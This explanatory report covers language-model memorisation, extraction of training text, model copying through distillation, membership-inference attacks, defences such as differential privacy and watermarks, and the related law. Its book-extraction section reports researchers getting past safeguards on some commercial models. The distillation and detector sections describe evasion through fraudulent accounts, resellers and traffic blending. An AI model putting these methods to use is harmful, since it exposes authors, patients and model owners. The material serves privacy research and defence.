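A model can also produce a passage from its training data without having memorised it, because some text is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with published training data, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the text word for word.

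When the continuation was ten tokens long, the model correctly continued 7.5% of the training passages. It would also correctly continue an estimated 1.8% of comparable new passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, the rate fell to 0.74% for training passages and an estimated 0.04% for new ones. The 0.04% came from a single match, which turned out to be text from the training data.

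The same comparison gives a cut-off for treating a passage as memorised. The researchers calculate the probability that the model would produce each continuation exactly, then rank the new passages by this probability. If they set the cut-off at the fifth highest of the 5,000, a comparable new passage has at most a 5 in 5,001 chance (about 0.1%) of exceeding it. At that rate, and after subtracting the expected false positives, they found that 2.6% of the 50-token continuations and 1.1% of the 10-token ones were memorised. Counting only exact matches had made the short continuations look about ten times as likely to be memorised as the long ones.

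Comparisons with new text can also show that a method does not detect memorisation. One published method searches for unusual prompts that make a model produce a chosen quotation, and treats success as evidence that the model memorised it. Cooper and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked equally well for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

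Requiring an exact match can also hide memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that a model had no chance of reproducing one passage exactly under the chosen settings, but an 86% chance of reproducing it with at most five tokens changed. It also finds that larger models generally have a higher extraction risk.

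Counting individual words, by contrast, overstates how much a model has memorized. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests models that fill in gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. One such model recovered 56% of the hidden tokens in passages it had trained on, but only 0.37% of the passages word for word. The visible words around a gap make many of the hidden ones easy to guess.

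### Whole books

Books are a good test of how much text a model can store because researchers have the originals. Cooper and colleagues studied four books that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had trained on. They paired each with a book the same author published after the model's training data ended. For every 50-token passage, they calculated the probability that the model would produce it exactly, given the 50 tokens before it. A passage in the older book counted as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the newer one. They first removed quotations from older works, such as the lines of Edgar Allan Poe in the newest *Hunger Games* novel.

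By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*. The cut-offs were low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, because a model is very unlikely to produce 50 particular tokens by chance. Each cut-off depends on a single comparison book, so the method can't give a false-positive rate. But the first three figures fell only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4% when the researchers multiplied the cut-offs by 100,000.

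Most of this memorised text would never come out in practice. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. With 100,000 attempts per passage, he could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if he accepted up to five changed tokens per passage. He would also need the 50 tokens before each passage, so this test measures what the model has stored and is of little use to someone without the book.

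In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, starting with only a short opening from each book. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original nearly word for word and in the right order. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book they recovered in each model's best run.

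| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The main part of the Claude run cost about $120, and the Gemini run cost about $2.50. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may still have memorised the rest. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. The providers had 90 days' notice before publication, and the method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended.

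Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of each of four books, two of which are still in copyright in the US. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less, and no model produced any of one book. None of the four models could continue even the opening of a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. That failure and the length of the matching passages make it very unlikely that the models were guessing the text of the other books.

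A bestseller is probably much easier to recover than a private record. People copy and quote it across the web, so a model is likely to train on parts of it many times, whereas Reyes's record might appear once. An attacker can also check a recovered chapter against the published book. Without the hospital's files, an attacker would have no comparable way to tell whether a plausible account of a gallbladder operation described a real patient.

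## Measures that limit copying and leakage, and what they cost

A lender that wants to keep its rule secret needs mostly different measures from a hospital that wants to protect its patients' records. Copying relies on the model's general behaviour, which the lender can't hide from the applicants it serves. Membership tests and reconstruction rely on what the model has learned from particular records, and a developer can often reduce that without changing much else.

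| Measure | Effect on copying | Effect on leaks about training records |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, rounding or blurring scores | More queries needed | Stops only the simpler attacks |
| Query limits and monitoring | Slows copies of large models | Little, because some membership tests take one query |
| Watermarks | Evidence after a theft | None |
| Regularisation and similar training methods | None | Often large on average, weak for unusual records |
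| Differential privacy | None | A proven limit for every record |

### Returning less

The easiest measure is to return less information with each prediction. Shokri and colleagues tested this on a neural network that sorted shoppers into 100 shopping styles. When the network returned all its probabilities, their attack correctly judged whether a person was in the training data 92% of the time. Returning only the three highest probabilities or rounding to three decimal places made no difference. Rounding to one decimal place lowered the attack's accuracy to 89%, and returning only the predicted style lowered it to 66%. For a network trained on hospital stays, returning only the label lowered the attack's accuracy from 83% to 73%.

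These restrictions didn't affect the models' accuracy, but they gave less protection than they first appeared to. Later label-only attacks, which alter a record and check whether the model's answer changes, regained most of the accuracy that earlier attacks had lost.

Adding noise to the scores also leaves a model open to attacks that use only its labels. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined a defence called HAMP, which replaces the model's probabilities with random ones but keeps the possible answers ranked in the same order. LiRA, which relies on the scores, flagged only 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attack that ignored the scores and checked whether the model still labelled 18 altered copies of each picture correctly flagged almost three times as many.

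Rounding does more to hinder copying. In the earlier two-input example, the lender's scores of 0.119, 0.269 and 0.5 would become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Solving the equations would then give an intercept of −2.2 and weights of 1.35 and 2.2, instead of the true values of −2, 1 and 2. But the rounded score still jumps from 0.1 to 0.2 where the true score is 0.15, so an outsider who finds that jump has an exact equation again. Finding each jump takes about 20 queries, instead of the one needed without rounding. Returning only the decision also slows copying without stopping it, as the label-only attacks showed. The lender can't return less than the decision, because it has to tell applicants whether they got the loan.

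### Limiting and watching queries

A query limit works only if the copier needs more queries than the limit allows. A limit of 1,000 a month would not protect a lender whose logistic regression an outsider can solve with 41 precise scores, but it would be a serious obstacle to someone copying a neural network from labels, which can take over 100,000 queries. Against tests of whether a person's record was in the training data, a limit helps mainly if the service also hides its scores, since a test that uses only labels can take thousands of queries per person.

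Copiers can also spread their queries over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from Anthropic's model Claude. It reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account, a number a legitimate business could easily reach. Much of the access came through resellers. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

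Anthropic responded by using tools to look for coordinated accounts and repetitive prompts, tightening checks on the types of account that copiers had exploited, and sharing information with other developers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, but gives no figures for how much copying its measures have prevented.

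A single query in an extraction attack may look ordinary, so detectors look at many queries together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that converts each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how far a batch of 1,500 queries differs from the service's normal traffic. The operator sets the alarm level using only normal traffic, without examples of attacks. In tests on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, the detector flagged 0.3% of normal batches and every batch made up entirely of attack queries. It flagged 94% of batches when attack queries made up 10% of the batch, and 59% when they made up 5%.

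A service that handles 10 million queries a day would have about 6,700 batches and 20 false alarms, and a small team could check those alarms. But each alarm covers a whole batch, so the team would still have to work out which accounts were responsible. The 41 queries needed to copy a simple model would make up less than 3% of a batch.

Older detectors did much worse on text. PRADA, designed for image queries, flagged 52% of normal users and 49% of attackers when Liu and colleagues ran it in its original form. They also tested the newer detector against copiers who chose queries that resembled normal traffic. When their queries made up 5% of a batch, the detector's success against them fell from 84% to 70%, but their copies agreed with the target on only 70% of test cases instead of 78%. A patient copier might do more damage by getting queries into the traffic that the operator treats as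 normal. When 5% of that reference traffic came from attackers, the newer detector flagged 63% of innocent batches.

### Marking the model

A watermark may help an owner prove that a model was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. The owner trains the model to give a chosen, odd answer to a set of secret inputs. A copy trained on the model's answers may learn to respond the same way, so the owner can test a suspect model by sending it the secret inputs.

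*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared four existing watermarks on an image classifier that was 93.6% accurate without one. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with each watermark and how often a copy made by one type of extraction attack gave the secret answer.

| Watermark | Accuracy of the marked model | Secret answers from the copy |
|---|---|---|
| EWE | 92.0% | 99.7% |
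| MEA-Defender | 85.9% | 99.2% |
| Blend | 93.6% | 43.0% |
| MBW | 73.8% | 10.0% |

The two watermarks that transferred reliably both reduced accuracy. A thief could also weaken them by training the stolen model further to disturb the regions where such marks tend to be. Xiao and colleagues used this method on the marked models and reduced the success rate of all four watermarks from at least 96% to under 10%, with little loss of accuracy.

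One watermark teaches the model an extra, invented category made up of unrelated inputs. The owner checks whether a suspect model still groups these inputs together. After attempts to remove the watermark, copied models still grouped 65% to 89% of them, depending on the data and the attack, compared with 7% to 15% for models without the watermark. The watermark reduced accuracy by under half a percentage point on four data sets and by 2.7 points on the fifth.

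Xiao and colleagues designed both the watermark and the removal method it withstood, so other attackers may do better. *T2S* (2026) describes a watermark that survived when the researchers made a further copy from the stolen one, and its success rate fell by no more than 0.5%. In *A surrogate ensemble fusion framework for robust watermark extraction in black-box models* (2026), Zhang, Luo and colleagues report recovering watermarks by querying the model and training surrogates, so an owner can't assume that a watermark will stay secret.

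### Training against overfitting

Regularisation, which in its simplest form penalises large weights during training, can make a model more private and more accurate. When Shokri and colleagues applied a moderate penalty to the shopping network, their attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 77%, and the network's accuracy on new shoppers rose from 66% to 72%. A stronger penalty reduced the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but the network's accuracy fell to 63%. The trade-off was worse for the hospital network, where a penalty strong enough to reduce the attack's accuracy to 52% also cut the network's accuracy from 55% to 35%.

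Varying the training pictures and starting from a pre-trained network also help. Jebreel and colleagues found that the combination cut LiRA's success on CIFAR-10 about twentyfold. A developer should probably take all of these steps anyway, because they tend to improve the model, but none of them guarantees any particular patient's privacy.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits the leak by proof. Take any two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that D includes one more record, such as Daniel Reyes's. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

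P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Training has to involve chance, or the two data sets would give two different models. ε is called the privacy budget, and smaller values are stricter. δ is a small allowance for failure, usually far below one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership tests follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to flag Reyes. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate for him, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

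TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate can't exceed about 0.27%. Flagging a record therefore multiplies the odds that it was in the training data by at most 2.7, which can raise a probability of 50% to at most 73%. With ε = 4, the limit on the true-positive rate rises to 5.5%. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula gives 298%, so it doesn't limit the true-positive rate.

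The guarantee applies to every record, however unusual, even if the attacker knows all the others. It also covers anything people later do with the model, so a surrogate trained on its answers can't reveal more about Reyes than the budget allows. But it doesn't protect the owner's rule, because an outsider can copy a differentially private logistic regression with as few queries as any other.

Privacy budgets add up when models are trained repeatedly on the same data. By the simplest accounting, a hospital that trains a new model on the same records every month, with ε = 1 each time, reaches a total ε of 12 by the end of the year. The guarantee also usually covers only one record, so a patient with three hospital stays in the data has weaker protection than a patient with one.

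### DP-SGD and its cost

The most common way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, calculates the change to the parameters that would reduce the loss on them, and makes a small change in that direction. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, describe how DP-SGD alters this:

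1. Choose the batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate separately how each record in the batch would change the parameters.
3. Scale down any record's change that is larger than a fixed limit.
4. Add the changes together, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and update the parameters.

Software called a privacy accountant then works out ε from the amount of noise, the batch size and the number of steps.

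Scaling down the largest changes limits how much any single patient's data can alter the model, and the noise hides any remaining influence. Both also make it harder for the model to memorise rare cases, which Feldman argues can lower its accuracy.

Mokhtari and colleagues measured the loss in performance on EyePACS, a collection of retinal photographs graded for damage from diabetes, with about 35,000 training images. The table shows how well the models ranked cases, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%.

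| Training | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public data | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet, last layer trained privately | 67.7% | 68.7% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet, whole network trained privately | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Pre-training on public images helped a lot, and raising ε from 1 to 3 improved the best network's accuracy by ten points. All of these models were far below 95.1%, the best published result for ordinary training.

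Results on standard datasets can give too favourable an impression of private training. At ε = 1, a network pre-trained on ImageNet classified 94.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline of about 56% for ordinary DP-SGD without any public data. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist of photographs of everyday objects, so a hospital with retinal scans shouldn't expect the same benefit from pre-training. On ImageNet itself, the best private result that *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) cites is 39.2%, with a weaker privacy guarantee of ε = 8.

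### Why a loose budget can still stop reconstruction

A budget of 8 is nearly useless as a guarantee against membership tests, but it may still prevent an attacker from rebuilding a record. Balle and colleagues proved a limit that depends on how well the attacker could do without the model. Let κ be the chance that the attacker's best guess, made without looking at the model, would be close enough to the real record to count as a success. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, then:

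P(successful reconstruction) ≤ κ × e^ε

If a blind guess at a patient's scan has a one-in-a-billion chance of being close enough, access to a model trained with ε = 8 raises that chance to at most about three in a million. A blind guess in a membership test is already right half the time, because there are only two possible answers, so the same ε guarantees almost no protection.

The limit therefore depends on what the attacker already knows. If he has narrowed Reyes's record down to 1,000 equally likely versions, κ is 0.001, and at ε = 8 the formula does not rule out a 100% chance of success. The same is true if he has the rest of the record and wants only one yes-or-no detail, such as whether Reyes smokes. A loose privacy budget therefore protects a whole scan much better than a single sensitive field.

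In experiments by Balle and colleagues on handwritten digits, differential privacy stopped their reconstruction attack even at large values of ε, with a negligible loss of model accuracy. At small values of ε, the attack still produced realistic digits, but they were the wrong ones.

### Testing a defence with shadow models

Developers who can't accept the drawbacks of DP-SGD often use a defence without a privacy guarantee and measure how well it works. A hospital could test such a defence by training many models with it, each on a different random selection of its records, and running a membership attack on each model with the others as shadow models. Aerni and colleagues trained 64 models per defence on CIFAR-10. Each model's training set contained a random half of the 500 pictures used to test for leakage, plus all of the other 49,500. The attacks on the 64 models produced 32,000 guesses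 about membership, half of them for non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% meant that 16 non-members were wrongly flagged as members.

They used this method to re-test five defences and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage about tenfold, partly because those evaluations averaged over all members. They then used 20,000 undefended models to measure how exposed each CIFAR-10 picture was. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA flagged 4% of members overall, but it flagged the most exposed picture in 99.9% of the models trained on it. They also described a "defence" that protects everyone except one person, whose membership it publishes. With a large enough data set, it would pass even the stricter test that Carlini and colleagues recommended, which measures the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

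Training 20,000 models to find the most exposed person is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 records, called canaries, that were likely to be just as exposed. Randomly mislabelled pictures worked well as canaries for ordinary training, but some defences needed different ones. One such defence, SELENA, splits the data among several models, then trains a final model on each record using only the predictions of models that were not trained on it. It leaked little about most pictures. But when a mislabelled picture had a near-copy elsewhere in the data, its wrong label could reach the final model through the copy. LiRA flagged 53% of such pictures, compared with 14% of mislabelled pictures without a near-copy.

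Another defence trained its final model entirely on synthetic images. On average it appeared to be the most private of the five, but LiRA flagged 72% of the mislabelled canaries, the second-worst result. Developers therefore can't safely assume that a model trained only on synthetic data won't reveal real people.

The earlier evaluations had also made DP-SGD look worse than it is, because none compared its defence with a DP-SGD model that was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues used much less noise and reached 91% accuracy. Their privacy budget was over 100 million, too large to give a useful guarantee, yet heuristic defences of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. Two defences reached 92% to 93% accuracy but leaked much more. When the researchers raised DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%, it also failed to protect the most exposed pictures. They tested only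 CIFAR-10, so the ranking of defences could differ on other datasets.

### Audits with one training run or none

Attacks are also a way to check a claimed privacy budget. The proof behind DP-SGD gives an upper limit on leakage, and a successful attack gives a lower limit. If the lower limit exceeds the claimed upper limit, the developer has made a mistake, often in the code.

Early audits of this kind needed hundreds or thousands of training runs, but newer ones need only one. Suppose the hospital tosses a coin for each of 1,000 records to decide whether to include it, trains once, and then guesses which were included. If the training satisfies ε = 1 and δ = 0, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right (e / (1 + e)), so the hospital should get no more than about 731 right. If it gets 800 right, the training almost certainly doesn't meet that guarantee.

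Outsiders can't randomly choose which records go into a model's training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for a finished model, using records that the auditor knows were or weren't in the training data. The two groups may differ in date or style, as they do in many tests on language models, which could let an auditor tell them apart even if the model leaks nothing. The auditor therefore trains a separate classifier to estimate, without using the audited model, how likely each record is to be a member. The more easily the classifier can tell whether a record is a member, the less a correct guess about it counts. In one version, the auditor keeps every guess about a record that the classifier rates 50% likely to be a member, a quarter of guesses at 80%, and only about 1% of guesses at 99%.

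Cebere and colleagues tried this on a small language model trained repeatedly on the same Wikipedia text, using machine-written text as non-members. They measured the leak as the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves like those in LiRA. After 150 passes over the data, the audit's lower bound on this distance was 1.86 without the correction and between 0.67 and 0.76 with it, depending on the classifier. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker could flag 11% of members if the distance were 1.86, but only 0.8% if it were 0.67. The corrected bound rose steadily during training, from about 0.2 after 37 passes, as one would expect from a model that was increasingly overfitting.

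The auditor needs a reliable list of some members, and the correction depends on how accurate the classifier's estimates are. If the company knows in advance which records the auditor will treat as non-members, it can hide the leak by training on those records or close copies. A low figure doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better attack might find more leakage.

Earlier researchers tested whether language models had memorised emails from the energy company Enron by comparing them with a collection of spam. Cebere and colleagues found that a classifier could tell the two collections apart almost perfectly without using the models. After they corrected for this, the minimum leak they could establish was zero, so the comparison couldn't show whether the models had memorised the emails.

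## What the law says about copying models and about personal data inside them

A lender that can't stop outsiders from studying its decisions might try to sue them. Its decision rule would normally qualify as a trade secret, which is valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. But unlike a patent, a trade secret doesn't give its owner a monopoly. Competitors may work out the same information by honest means, which under both EU and US law include reverse engineering, or studying a finished product to learn how it works.

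### Studying a product that anyone can use

In the EU, Article 3 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) allows people to acquire a trade secret by observing, studying, taking apart or testing a product that the owner has made available to the public. They may do the same with a product they lawfully possess, unless a valid duty forbids it. The lender's online eligibility checker is open to everybody, so the journalist who tests it with made-up applicants has a good argument that she is acting lawfully.

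But the checker's terms of use might forbid reverse engineering. Under recital 16 of the European Union directive, reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", although the law can limit such contracts. Article 3 doesn't clearly attach this condition to products available to the public, so a court could rule either way. A 2009 EU directive on software cancels contract terms that stop a lawful user from testing how a program works. But it protects only people with a right to use a copy of the program, and customers of an online service never get a copy.

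Article 4 also makes it unlawful to acquire a secret through conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", which could cover a rival lender that poses as thousands of customers. Article 5 protects people who use a secret to exercise freedom of expression, including press freedom, or to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, so the journalist might have a defence that the rival lacks.

US federal law bans acquiring trade secrets by "improper means". The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, and expressly excludes reverse engineering. An archived manual for prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *1136. Defenses*, advises them to establish how the defendant got the information, because a thief can't escape liability by showing that somebody could have reverse-engineered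 it. A lender could argue that an auditor's made-up applicants count as misrepresentation, and the statute doesn't define the term.

A rule that outsiders can easily work out may not be a trade secret. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of protection in US law. Features that anyone can see have no protection, while features that take real effort to uncover are protected against theft but not against reverse engineering. The code of most online services is fully protected in practice, because outsiders can study what a service does but not see its code.

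The whole rule of a simple model can be worked out from its answers. If 41 queries are enough to recover a logistic regression, a court might decide that its weights are "readily ascertainable" and so not a trade secret. A large language model's weights would remain protected, because no known attack has recovered more than the last layer of a commercial model from its answers.

### Contracts, copyright and computer misuse

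Contracts probably restrict copying more than trade-secret law does, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls them "the real battleground". Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, notes that Anthropic's consumer terms forbid developing competing products, reverse engineering, scraping and automated access, among other things. Most of those bans would also apply to an auditor with no interest in competing. Jenkins thinks it debatable whether such terms would count as unfair under EU law. They bind only people who accept them, so they would not restrict an investigator like ProPublica, which got its COMPAS scores through a public records request.

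Copyright is a weaker obstacle because it protects expression, such as a program's text, and a surrogate copies none of the target's code. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that AI-generated text has no copyright in the US without enough human authorship, and Jenkins adds that providers usually pass any rights in the output to the user. American courts have been less tolerant when the copied material was written by people. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the court rejected the fair-use defence of a company that had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing research tool.

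In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also matters to outsiders, because it prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms generally doesn't violate the Act, but evading a technical barrier can. Sokhansanj argues that a copier who returns under a false identity after the provider has cut off access might be liable. Mandel and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't stop people from observing an online service by hand but could seriously constrain large-scale automated access. The journalist's few thousand applications fall somewhere between those two cases.

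### The dispute over distillation

All of these rules came up in the 2026 argument over distillation, the training of one language model on another's answers. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In it, they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and of using intermediaries to get around regional restrictions. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale of these campaigns, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

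Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek carried out the extraction for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in early 2025. They also list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, as one of the sources.

*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy calling the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". At talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reported that exchange and states that distillation is not illegal. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator where the line falls between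 ordinary use of foreign models and organised collection of training data.

American companies distill competitors' models too. Sokhansanj recounts that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Those who call this theft argue that distillation tries to extract what a model has learned, whereas reverse engineering normally studies a finished product. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes the secret, on this view, as the whole body of learned representations that cost billions of dollars to build. Sokhansanj replies that copiers receive only the kind of answers any customer can get, which are hard to call secret.

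The closest precedent Sokhansanj finds is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a US appeals court allowed a claim over the mass scraping of online life-insurance quotes. Each quote was public, but the scraper had allegedly collected enough of the underlying database to compete with its owner. The case also involved copied software code, so it may not help a chatbot company much. It might matter more to a lender, whose eligibility checker works a lot like a quote service. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) presented another suit as a test of whether extracting information from an AI model is lawful reverse engineering. Sokhansanj mentions a recent case with a similar claim that settled before a court could decide it.

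A company would also have to prove that the copying happened. Its logs can show that somebody sent millions of prompts, but not that the answers were used to train a particular model. Tests on the suspect model can be wrong, and one has flagged models that were not copies, only trained on similar data.

In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The bill had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to act. Another bill would have NIST work with industry to define a "distillation attack", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

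Measures against distillation could also hurt auditors. The security agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. An auditor who opens a new account and sends thousands of varied prompts may look much like a copier, and could unknowingly train a surrogate on altered answers.

### Asking the owner for an explanation

Someone turned down by a model doesn't need to copy it to find out why if the owner has to explain the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22).

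*Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract because of a bad score from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. She later obtained a score from the agency that showed very good credit, but when she asked for details, it cited trade secrets. The Court held that she was entitled to all the relevant information about the procedure and principles that had produced her result, in a form she could understand. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

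Bauer and colleagues think the duty could in principle extend even to a model's learned parameters, if seeing them would help. But the Court held that handing over a complex formula would not be a good enough explanation, and suggested telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

That kind of explanation also makes copying easier. If the lender tells a declined applicant that she would have been approved with an income of 27,000 instead of 25,000, she learns one point on the border between "approve" and "decline". For a linear rule with a dozen inputs, a dozen exact points from different applicants would normally be enough to work out the whole border. Bauer and colleagues expect lenders to realise that what they tell a customer is unlikely to stay confidential for long.

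Other laws add to this right:

- The EU's Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to a clear explanation from a person when a lender assesses them automatically.
- Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.
- California's new rules, which take effect in 2027, require notice before automated decisions, a way to opt out and a way to appeal.

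An explanation of one lending decision can't show whether the lender treats a whole postcode unfairly. Bednarz and Przhedetsky argued in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It* (2023) that trade secrecy shields scoring tools from regulators and researchers as well as customers. A lender that buys its model from another company may not be able to inspect it either.

Regulators now have stronger rights than researchers. The trade-secrets directive doesn't override laws that require companies to disclose information to public authorities, though the authorities may have to keep it confidential. The AI Act gives regulators access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and to its source code if other tests have proved insufficient. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers vetted by a regulator a right to data from the largest online platforms, but not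 from lenders or hospitals.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets Daniel Reyes ask the hospital whether it is using his data and for what purposes, which is simpler than running a membership test. The hospital has to answer, but he may have no way to check whether the answer is true.

### Whether a model is itself personal data

If the hospital's model counts as personal data about its patients, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the files used to train it. Selling the model would require a legal basis, and Reyes might be able to demand that the hospital remove his data from it.

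The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, information is anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and available technology. Regulators at first disagreed about what this meant for models. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, because its parameters record only statistical links between fragments of words.

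In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about anyone in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or by accident. The Board lists membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction among the attacks a developer could test.

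The likelihood must be insignificant for everyone. An average can hide a few badly exposed records, so a hospital that reports only the average hasn't shown that it meets this condition. Passing the tests isn't proof either. The Board warns that resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. Differential privacy limits the leak for every record, but no one has said how small the privacy budget must be for the likelihood to count as "insignificant".

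What a positive membership test reveals also depends on whose data trained the model. If a lender trained its model only on people in arrears, the test reveals that a customer was in arrears, but if a hospital trained its model on all its patients, the test may add little to what the attacker already knew from the record.

A nearest-neighbour model keeps its training records, so a hospital that sells one trained on its patients' records is selling patient data. Large language models are harder to classify. Cooper and colleagues counted some passages as memorised even though extracting them would take about 10²¹ attempts. The model has clearly learned those passages, but it is difficult to call that many attempts a means reasonably likely to be used.

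Recital 26 covers the means available to the organisation responsible for the data as well as to other people, so attacks that only the hospital could carry out may matter too. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes may be personal for an organisation that can trace the codes back to people but not for a recipient that can't. By the same reasoning, a model might be personal data for the hospital but not for a customer. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR.

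Rulings on what a model has memorised have come mainly from copyright cases. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) dates courts' interest in the status of the model itself to November 2025, when the English High Court held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models reproduced. It also found that the models contained the lyrics, reasoning that they could not have produced such long and complex texts by coincidence.

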